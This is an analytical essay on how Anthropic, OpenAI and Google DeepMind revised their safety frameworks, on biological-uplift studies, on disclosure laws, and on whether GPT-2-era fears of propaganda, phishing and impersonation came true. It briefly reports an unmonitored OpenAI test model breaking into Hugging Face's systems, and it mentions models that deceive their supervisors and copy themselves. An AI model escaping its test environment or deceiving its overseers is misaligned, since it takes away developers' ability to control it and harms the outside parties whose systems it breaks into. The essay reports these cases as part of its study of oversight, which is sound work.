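Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if its safeguards were not ready. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says in the current version that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

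Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. It often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, so it had only a weak case to put to governments and other companies. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company acting alone might be unable to take the precautions needed at higher levels. On this last point, it cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the strongest standard of protection for model weights was not yet achievable.

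All three may be true, but none is evidence that the dangers are smaller than Anthropic thought in 2023, and Anthropic did not present them as such. Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet, so it was changing its rule because of a forecast. Anthropic could have kept the old promise on paper by defining the higher levels so loosely that they were easy to meet. In its favour, it said it had rejected this because it would undermine the intent of the policy.

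In return, Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months that sets out the remaining danger and why it thinks the benefits justify it. It also committed to publishing a list of safety goals and grading its own progress. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

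Anthropic made many smaller changes too. The table lists the main ones, with the reasons in the policy's changelog.

| Version | Change | Effect | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of three | Looser | The short interval led to rushed tests |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided prompts more testing, and no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | Looser | The levels first chosen did not call for those safeguards |
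| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic must argue that a model is well short of a threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance | Mixed | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources | Tighter | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | Theft by a few employees adds little to the dangers at this level |
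| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on new kinds of biological and chemical weapons | Unclear | To match the danger more closely |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Looser | Some of the information is too sensitive for a growing company |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose where it has cut material from a public risk report | Tighter | It already did so |

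Some of these reasons concern the danger itself. If self-copying at the level first chosen is harmless, Anthropic was right to stop treating it as a trigger. Other reasons concern the company's convenience, at least in part. Before it doubled the evaluation interval, Anthropic had missed the old deadline by three days, one of several small lapses listed on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). The change on insiders took effect eight days before the company first applied ASL-3 to a model. The stated reason for that change may still be correct, but a developer that edits a requirement just before having to meet it gives people reason to suspect that it fitted the rule to what it could do.

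The 2026 rewrite also narrowed the threshold for weapons made by amateurs. The 2025 version covered nuclear and radiological weapons and did not require that the weapon be capable of catastrophic damage. The announcement of the rewrite did not explain the change. The ASL-3 precautions were once a condition of release. Anthropic now plans to maintain or improve on them and expects to meet its own recommendation for the industry, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

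In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the new wording, a model would not cross it if overall progress held steady or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that in November the company still reported in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Under the policy, an outside reviewer must now examine any risk report on such models from which Anthropic has cut important information.

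### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, tracked four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and models acting autonomously. OpenAI graded each from low to critical and promised not to release a model that presented more than a medium risk. In April 2025 it replaced the four grades with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it is released, and a model at the Critical level must also have them during development.

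The change was smaller than it looks. The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so both versions let OpenAI release a dangerous model if its safeguards were good enough. The old version also required OpenAI to publish a grade for the remaining risk. Now an internal group of safety leaders advises on whether the safeguards suffice and OpenAI's leadership decides, which will be harder for outsiders to check. To make up for this, OpenAI promised to report on its safeguards as well as its models' abilities. Its reason for the overhaul was that earlier models had been safe because they were weak, and it expected to have to rely on safeguards soon.

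OpenAI loosened other parts of the rule. It moved nuclear and radiological threats, along with some kinds of autonomy, to a new list of research categories, which it studies without setting thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split. Some praised the clearer categories, while Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer had to test fine-tuned versions of its models. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that don't appear in the standard version. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's own list of changes was incomplete, so readers have to compare the two documents to see what loosened.

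The new framework required OpenAI to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet worked out what those would be. The question became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI thought its coming model Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused work on Astra and announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. Another of its unreleased models had just broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

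Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated it. The company responded by tightening its rules to require continuous monitoring when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success at tasks. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing required.

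Google DeepMind's framework works in much the same way, with thresholds it calls critical capability levels. The May 2024 version covered biological threats, cyberattacks, autonomy and AI research. In February 2025 the company widened the biological category to include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, two months before OpenAI stopped tracking the last two. It also added an approach to models that might deceive the people supervising them. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could use to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It cited its own research on how AI systems manipulate people as the reason.

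### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI had moved the other way on manipulation, removing persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Of the dangers in the 2023 version, persuasion was the closest to what OpenAI had feared from GPT-2. It was also the only one on which OpenAI rated GPT-4o above "low" in August 2024, at the bottom of the medium range. In a February 2025 update for an international summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion among the risks it evaluated.

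OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would handle persuasion by other means, including its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI also restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. OpenAI kept these protections, but none includes a test that could delay a release.

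The announcement says a tracked danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. In the announcement, OpenAI does not explain which of these criteria persuasion failed. The last is an obvious candidate, because disinformation usually works slowly. Severity is another, because the framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A propaganda campaign that swung an election might cause neither. OpenAI could therefore drop persuasion from the list because of how it defined harm, without any finding that models persuade poorly or that persuasion does no damage.

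There is still a reasonable case for the decision. Persuasion is hard to measure in a laboratory, and a developer that hosts its model can cut off propagandists when it finds them, whereas cutting off a user after a biological attack would be too late. Experience since 2019 may also support a more relaxed view of disinformation, but OpenAI did not cite any in its announcement.

The change did not become the norm, either. Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold five months later. Tse and colleagues adopted large-scale persuasion as one of the red lines in their framework for open-weight models in November 2026, and DeepSeek included harmful manipulation in its policy in December. A developer's definitions seem to matter a good deal, since companies with access to much the same evidence made opposite decisions about whether to include persuasion.

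### When a rival releases a risky model

OpenAI also wrote in the April 2025 framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

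Other developers had similar exceptions. Before its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy included a footnote stating that the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. If it did so, it would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

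Anthropic's current policy moves its treatment of competitors out of a footnote. If the danger from the whole industry is high and Anthropic carries on partly because its share of that danger is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, an account of the benefits and a record of what it did to warn the public. If it relies heavily on that argument, the report needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. Anthropic also promised that if it has a clear lead with a model that can greatly speed up AI research, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay its own models until their safeguards are good enough.

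The argument for these clauses is the one OpenAI used when it released GPT-2 in full, that restraint does little good once others have something equivalent. Now as then, that argument is not evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than the rival is only weakly reassuring, because the least careful developer then determines how far everyone else may lower their standards. The duty to announce the change is more useful, since it would at least let outsiders see that a standard had changed and why. In each case, though, the developer itself decides whether the conditions are met.

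### When models approached the biological thresholds

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for helping amateurs make weapons, though it had not established this. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer by itself, and treated a release as High for biology for the first time. OpenAI also said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and called the rating a precaution. Both companies released their models to the public with extra safeguards.

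In these cases the thresholds worked as intended, since each company added protection while the evidence was still uncertain. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers.

The evidence has stayed uncertain. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) and OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) both tested models of the GPT-4 generation. Anthropic ran a trial for the release of Claude Opus 4. Two larger projects published results in February 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, from the research group Active Site, tested people in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, from researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio, gave novices problems to solve on a computer.

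| Study | Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Plan a biological attack over seven weeks, with or without a language model | 12 teams of about three | No significant difference in how workable experts found the plans |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Answer questions about the stages of making a biological threat, with or without GPT-4 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Accuracy higher by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, neither clearly significant |
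| Anthropic, 2025 | Write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon in two days | Small groups | Average score of 63 percent with Claude Opus 4, 25 percent with the internet only |
| Active Site, 2026 | Carry out laboratory steps that resemble those for producing a virus | 153 novices | 5.2 percent completed the core steps with models, 6.6 percent with the internet only |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | Solve biology problems on a computer | Novices, on eight sets of tasks | About four times as accurate with models as with the internet only |

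The early null results are weak evidence of safety, because the samples were small and the models are long out of date. Uplift appears to have grown a great deal since then on written tasks, but it has been hard to find in the laboratory. The Active Site trial is the best evidence for the view that knowledge from a chatbot does not make an amateur a competent virologist, but its main result rests on only nine people who finished, four with models and five without. Participants with models did better on four of the five separate steps. In cell culture, for example, 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The trial is consistent with either no uplift or a moderate amount.

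Another limitation is that the participants worked with models in the summer of 2025, and developers had released stronger ones before the results came out. In February 2026, Anthropic described the resulting situation as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue convincingly that the risk was low. Yet those tests could not show that the risk was high, and an extensive laboratory trial that it had supported gave ambiguous results. These studies don't justify loosening biological precautions today, but they also don't show that a model of late 2026 would let an amateur build a weapon.

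### Testing time and system cards

In 2025 there were signs that developers were rushing the safety tests their frameworks depend on. The Financial Times reported in April that OpenAI had cut the time for these tests from months to days, and that some testers of its o3 model had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 was given six months, and said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned these reports alongside OpenAI's new framework, which calls for automated tests that can keep up with more frequent releases.

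OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That is plausible for question-and-answer tests, which a computer can run overnight, but less so for the slow discovery of abilities nobody thought to test for. Because the report relied on unnamed testers and OpenAI did not publish its testing times, outsiders could not tell how much thoroughness had been lost.

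The record on system cards is easier to check, because they are public. A system card, or model card, is the report in which a developer sets out a model's test results and safeguards. Several arrived late in 2025 or not at all:

- OpenAI launched its research tool Deep Research on 2 February and published the system card on 25 February.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a model card and published a short one about three weeks later. It explained that the first release had been experimental.
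- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
- Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. Google said it was meeting them. Google's distinction between experimental and general release is hard to accept as a safety argument, since the public could already use the model and could misuse it under either label. OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 is stronger, because a model weaker than its predecessors adds less danger. But as the frontier advances, this exemption, like DeepSeek's lower tiers, covers stronger models each year.

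Practice has since improved in some respects. OpenAI (2026) published a system card on the day it released GPT-6 Astra and has added dated notes when it changed the tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that the outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the law require embedded evaluators, risk assessments and audits. Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.

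It is less clear how well the companies staff this work. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

### What the law now requires

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers have made parts of them compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports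 that the law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to produce frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The July 2025 code of practice describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must write a framework, follow it and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. They must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI has signed, so in Europe it must assess a risk similar to one it removed from its own framework three months before the code appeared. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how it meets the Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach.

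None of these laws sets a biological threshold or a minimum level of protection against amateurs using a chatbot. Developers still choose both and can change them, but in California a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

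## Whether the harms feared in 2019 arrived

OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were more ordinary than the catastrophes that safety frameworks mostly deal with, which have not happened. After seven years, we can check most of those fears. The table restates them, and two related worries of the time (fake product reviews and a loss of trust in text), as testable predictions.

| Fear in 2019 | Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 |
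|---|---|---|
| False news and fake social media posts | Propagandists produce more for less money, and their text persuades people | True of output and, in experiments, of persuasion; most covert campaigns that developers caught found few readers |
| Spam and phishing | Machine-written messages fool people as well as skilled human ones do | True of later models; the added losses are unknown |
| Impersonation | Models help people pose as real persons or institutions | True of later models, often combined with faked images or voices |
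| Fake reviews | Machine-written reviews get past readers and filters | Possible since 2019; no reliable count |
| Loss of trust in text | People come to doubt genuine writing | Unknown |

### Experiments during the staged release

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether readers would believe news stories written by GPT-2. In an early round, the researchers picked the most readable outputs by hand. Readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66 percent of the time. For the two larger models the figure was around 75 percent, about the same as for genuine New York Times articles.

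Kreps and McCain repeated the study without choosing stories by hand, since a propagandist working at scale would not do so. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all starting from the first sentence of a Times article about a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. About 200 people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined these ratings into a credibility score out of 10, which averaged 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the full GPT-2.

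The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, although the full model received more perfect scores, 19 compared with 14. Readers often noticed errors but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author, according to Solaiman and colleagues.

The small gap in credibility between those two models helped OpenAI decide on the full release, but it could not show that either was harmless. Kreps and McCain had asked whether a story seemed credible, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

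OpenAI also built a detector that was right about 95 percent of the time on a test set half written by GPT-2. Its flags would be less reliable where machine-written text is rarer. If a machine wrote one in every hundred posts on a website, and the detector classified 95 percent of each kind correctly, then among 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 written by people. About five out of six flags would be wrong. OpenAI thought 95 percent accuracy was too low for a detector to work alone.

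The detector also did worse on short passages. Its accuracy passed 90 percent only at around 70 words, which is longer than many social media posts. People could also fine-tune the model, and when the team fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an earlier, simpler detector dropped to 76 percent. Solaiman and colleagues therefore expected websites to depend more on metadata that a better language model doesn't make easier to fake, such as how quickly an account writes, how many accounts share an internet address and who is connected to whom.

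The researchers at the Middlebury Institute played the role of an extremist group. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of manifestos, speeches and political writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist. They then collected about 50 texts from each version by having it complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. The models quickly picked up the vocabulary and arguments of their sources, but they also made mistakes. The white supremacist version briefly attacked Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos had set out arguments against it to refute them.

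Grover, a model that both generates and detects fake news, identified only a small share of the machine-written extremist texts. But it almost never misclassified human writing as machine-written, so the Middlebury team argued that a network would deserve suspicion even if only one or two percent of its posts were flagged. The team showed that an extremist could build a propaganda generator but did not test whether the propaganda would persuade anyone.

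OpenAI looked for misuse by watching public forums. It divided the people it was worried about into amateurs, moderately skilled programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as intelligence agencies. Talk of misuse on the forums had died down by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI did not observe any activity by intelligence agencies, although it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

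The best-known abuse of GPT-2 was an experiment. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a fine-tuned version to send 1,001 comments to a US government consultation on health insurance in Idaho, more than half of all the comments it received. He then told the officials and withdrew the comments. He reported in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) that people could do no better than guess which comments were real. So GPT-2 was good enough for at least one of the uses OpenAI had feared, but there is no well-documented case of a hostile group using it to do serious damage.

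### Whether machine-written propaganda persuades

When researchers studied GPT-3, which OpenAI had released only as a hosted model, they shifted their focus from credibility to persuasion. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein and colleagues compared real propaganda articles with GPT-3's articles on the same topics. Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4 percent agreed with the propaganda's claim, compared with 47.4 percent of those who read the original article and 43.5 percent of those who read GPT-3's version.

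Short posts gave a similar result. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment in which Spitale and colleagues showed true and false tweets to 697 people in five countries. The participants could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. They were also slightly worse at recognising falsehoods written by GPT-3, scoring 0.89 against 0.92 for those written by people. The more important finding is that GPT-3 was no worse than people at work that propagandists otherwise have to pay for.

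By 2025, models could respond to people's arguments in conversation. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the listener, but they also made the models less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported the result stated in its title.

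These findings complicate OpenAI's reasoning in 2019, which treated a model's size as the best guide to its danger. If training for persuasion matters more than size, the developer's tests of the released version may understate what a campaign could do with it, because anyone who has the weights can do the extra training.

In all of these experiments, though, researchers gave participants the text to read, whereas a propagandist has to find an audience first. *Generative propaganda* comes closer to real conditions because it studied DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia, before and after the site began using AI tools. With the tools, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. The researchers also showed survey participants articles on the war in Ukraine from both periods, and the newer ones were about as persuasive as the old. OpenAI's prediction of cheaper disinformation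 was therefore correct for at least one working propaganda outlet, although we cannot tell from the higher output how many more people the site misled.

### How many people the campaigns reached

AI developers now publish regular reports on the misuse they find. OpenAI and Anthropic grade covert influence campaigns on the six-category Breakout Scale. In Category One, a campaign stays on one platform and does not spread. In Category Three, it reaches several communities on several platforms, and in Category Four it gets into mainstream media. The campaigns in the table come from four 2026 reports, three by OpenAI (*Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*) and one by Anthropic (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*).

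| Campaign | What it produced | Category | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts in China blaming American data centres for high electricity prices | Comments and images on X | One | OpenAI |
| French advertising agency running about 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Two | Anthropic |
| Turkish company selling election manipulation in Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Two | Anthropic |
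| Accounts in Russia promoting a supposed expert institute | Posts linking to the institute's website | Three, lower end | OpenAI |
| Rybar, a network on Telegram and X with Russian origins | Posts and comments in several languages | Three, upper end | OpenAI |
| Pro-Russian articles, many under the name of an apparently invented scholar | Long articles on African news sites | Four, lower end | OpenAI |
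| Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic | Daily radio broadcasts | Four | Anthropic |

Audience size depended little on the amount of text. The French agency's nearly 9,000 articles drew hardly any readers, while the operation in the Central African Republic had a radio station. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material.

OpenAI found something close to a natural experiment on how follower counts affect a tweet's reach. A user linked to Rybar had ChatGPT write seven tweets at once, and six of them later appeared on different X accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. Because the same model had written both in response to the same prompt, OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably made the difference.

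This fits Yochai Benkler's doubt in 2019 that easier text production would change much. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) similarly reports that propagandists from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia use AI to research, write and translate, but that none of this has given them a breakthrough capability. The evidence so far supports Benkler on mass persuasion by covert accounts, but less so where a propagandist already has an audience, because AI lets a small staff fill a whole schedule.

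Platforms also stopped some campaigns before they could grow. In late 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who had just become Japan's prime minister. According to the report, platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within the first few days. None of the videos OpenAI could find afterwards had more than four views. But we can't tell how much the removals contributed to the campaign's failure, since new accounts with no followers usually get ignored anyway.

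The companies' cases are also unrepresentative. Anthropic chose its most notable ones, and it sometimes caught a campaign while the operators were still building it. Operators who avoid detection may do better than those who get caught. Both companies also have an interest in showing that they stop misuse early.

Studies of elections do not depend on what AI companies choose to report. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during that year's British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no evidence that they meaningfully affected the results. This is reassuring about 2024, but effects too small for such a study to detect could still decide an election, and the models have improved a great deal since. Attempts to influence elections with AI have also continued.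 Anthropic's 2026 cases include false stories about Moldova's president before the country's parliamentary election and fake grassroots posts prepared for Kenya's 2027 election.

### Phishing, scams and impersonation

Of the harms feared in 2019, phishing has most clearly arrived. A phisher can succeed with one convincing message to the right person, whereas a propagandist needs an audience.

Heiding and colleagues tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Ordinary phishing emails got 12 percent of their recipients to click on the link. Emails that human experts wrote for each recipient got 54 percent, as did emails from an AI that researched the targets and wrote to them without help. With some human help, the AI's rate was 56 percent. Each group had only about 25 people, too few to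 compare AI with experts precisely, but both beat ordinary phishing by too much for chance to explain. Personalized emails had always worked better than ordinary ones, but writing them had taken a skilled person's time.

In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described how attackers were using AI to work faster on reconnaissance, malware and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access). In May it added that attackers were asking models to map the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies to write better lures.

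In the most serious case, Anthropic in 2026 banned a Russian-speaking espionage group whose activity matched that of Midnight Blizzard, which other investigators had already described. The banned group's targets included Ukrainian and other European government bodies and makers of military drones. AI agents registered the web addresses, set up the servers, sent the phishing emails and watched for recipients who fell for them, while the human operators mostly adjusted the agents' instructions. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, and the group stole email records from at least eight through one of its phishing platforms.

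In 2019 OpenAI imagined a model that wrote phishing messages. By 2026 writing was a small part of what AI did for attackers. GPT-2 could not have set up a server, so this harm came with later models. The reason for worrying was still much the same. Anthropic stressed that the attacks it saw used familiar techniques, but that the labour now cost less.

Criminals use AI in more mundane ways. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that they generally added it to their existing methods instead of inventing new ones. One group, probably in Cambodia, ran a fake dating agency aimed at young Indonesian men. An AI chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and passed the men on to human staff, who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages urging them to pay for a series of "missions". OpenAI thought the group was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its evidence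 came mainly from what the scammers typed, and it could not verify their figures.

Another group targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It invented at least six law firms, posed as real lawyers and copied the FBI's website for reporting internet crime. The scammers used ChatGPT most often for translation, but also to make a fake bar association card and write replies in the style of an American lawyer. The FBI issued public warnings about the scam.

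The impersonation feared in 2019 has happened in these cases and in some political ones. One operator in Anthropic's report copied a real activist's account and held live conversations with the activist's contacts in Iran. A pro-Russian campaign that Google tracks appears to have cloned the voices of real journalists. OpenAI's 2019 list covered only text, and fake voices and pictures have since made impersonation more convincing than text alone could.

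Nobody has established how much AI has increased fraud overall. Romance scams and phishing were common long before language models, and victims seldom know whether a machine wrote the message that fooled them. Even a good count of frauds involving AI would not show the increase, because many of the same criminals would have carried on without AI, perhaps more slowly and in fewer languages.

### Fake reviews, everyday writing and trust

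In 2019 Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to write reviews in the style of Yelp and Amazon, and readers found them convincing. OpenAI had published this 124-million-parameter model on the first day because it seemed safe enough. The finding complicates the reasoning behind the staged release, since a small model was sufficient for a short text on a narrow subject. The researchers' best detector caught the fake Amazon reviews with 97 percent accuracy, but they did not test it against an opponent trying to evade it.

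Nobody has a dependable figure for how many online reviews machines have written since 2019. Any count has to rely on detectors, which are least reliable on short texts. It also wouldn't measure the harm itself, which is that people buy worse products or honest businesses lose customers.

Counting machine-written text in general is easier, because researchers can estimate its share of a large collection from shifts in word choice, without judging any single document. Using this method in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Liang and colleagues estimated that by late 2024 language models had helped write about 18 percent of the text in consumer complaints to a US financial regulator, up to 24 percent in corporate press releases and about 14 percent in United Nations press releases.

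The flood of machine-written text did arrive, but most of it in these collections comes from people writing complaints and announcements they would have had to write anyway. Some of those who complained to the regulator may have made their case better than they could have alone. A rising share of machine-written text therefore does not show that harm is rising.

Text generators may still affect how much people trust what they read. A little more mistrust would be a success by OpenAI's 2019 standard, while a habit of dismissing genuine reports would be a harm. Researchers can't distinguish the two by only asking people whether they trust the news. Politics, social media and the news business also affect the answers. Researchers would have needed careful measurements from before 2019 and a comparable public without access to the models to isolate the effect of text generators, and they had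 neither.

### Tracing harm to a release decision

To blame a release for a harm, we would have to know which model the people responsible used, how they got access to it, and what they would have done without it. There is no documented harm on any scale from GPT-2, and the damage described in the 2026 reports came from models that developers built years later. Those models would probably have appeared even if OpenAI had never released the full GPT-2, since other groups had already reproduced it. The 2019 decision could have affected later harm mainly by influencing how other developers behaved.

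For hosted models, the developer often knows which model the culprits used and how they reached it, but seldom knows what they would have done without it. AI may contribute little, as with the supposed expert institute that Russian accounts promoted. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. The operators had used ChatGPT mainly for posts advertising the site, which a person could have written in an afternoon. AI contributed more to the Russian espionage group's operation, where at every stage it did work that would otherwise have taken a team of specialists.

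Hosted access let the companies notice and ban these people. Anthropic also reported that, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of its cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but attackers also had less time with the newest models during the period the report covers, December 2025 to August 2026.

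The Takaichi campaign shows how limited a refusal can be. ChatGPT refused to help plan it, but about two weeks later the same user came back with the progress report, so the campaign had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports the user uploaded described a much larger effort that had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts and relied partly on Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, running on its own computers.

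This is the closest link in the 2026 reports between a 2019 fear and the release of open weights. It is still a weak one, because OpenAI could not tell which texts those models had written or what the operation would have done without them. The models' developers could not see the operation, and OpenAI found out only because the user wanted help with the wording of official reports. Most operators with their own copy of a model will not make that mistake, so public threat reports will tend to show more misuse of hosted models than of open-weight ones, regardless of which does more harm.

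## What an uneventful release can teach

Nobody has documented serious harm from GPT-2, and many people infer that OpenAI's caution in 2019 was a mistake and that developers were right to abandon it. Abandoning it could be justified updating, which means changing a standard because of evidence that bears on the original reasons for it. For example, a developer that holds back a model for fear of automated spam has a good reason to publish it after finding that existing filters catch nearly everything the model writes. If the developer instead publishes because people have stopped worrying about spam, the decision may turn out to be right, but the developer has learned nothing about the danger.

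Evidence can also justify a stricter standard, as it did when OpenAI tightened its monitoring after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The argument from a quiet record

The case for relaxing has four steps:

1. Developers were cautious because they estimated that a release could do serious harm.
2. Releasing the models tested that estimate.
3. Little harm followed.
4. The estimate should therefore come down, and the caution with it.

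OpenAI never had an estimate of GPT-2's risk in the strict sense. Solaiman and colleagues recalled that the team worried about cheaper disinformation but was unsure how to characterise the risk. Much of the caution came from this uncertainty, which a quiet release does reduce. But OpenAI also wanted to rehearse a procedure for stronger models, and no developer can take back published weights. Both of these reasons for caution would stand even if GPT-2 were completely harmless.

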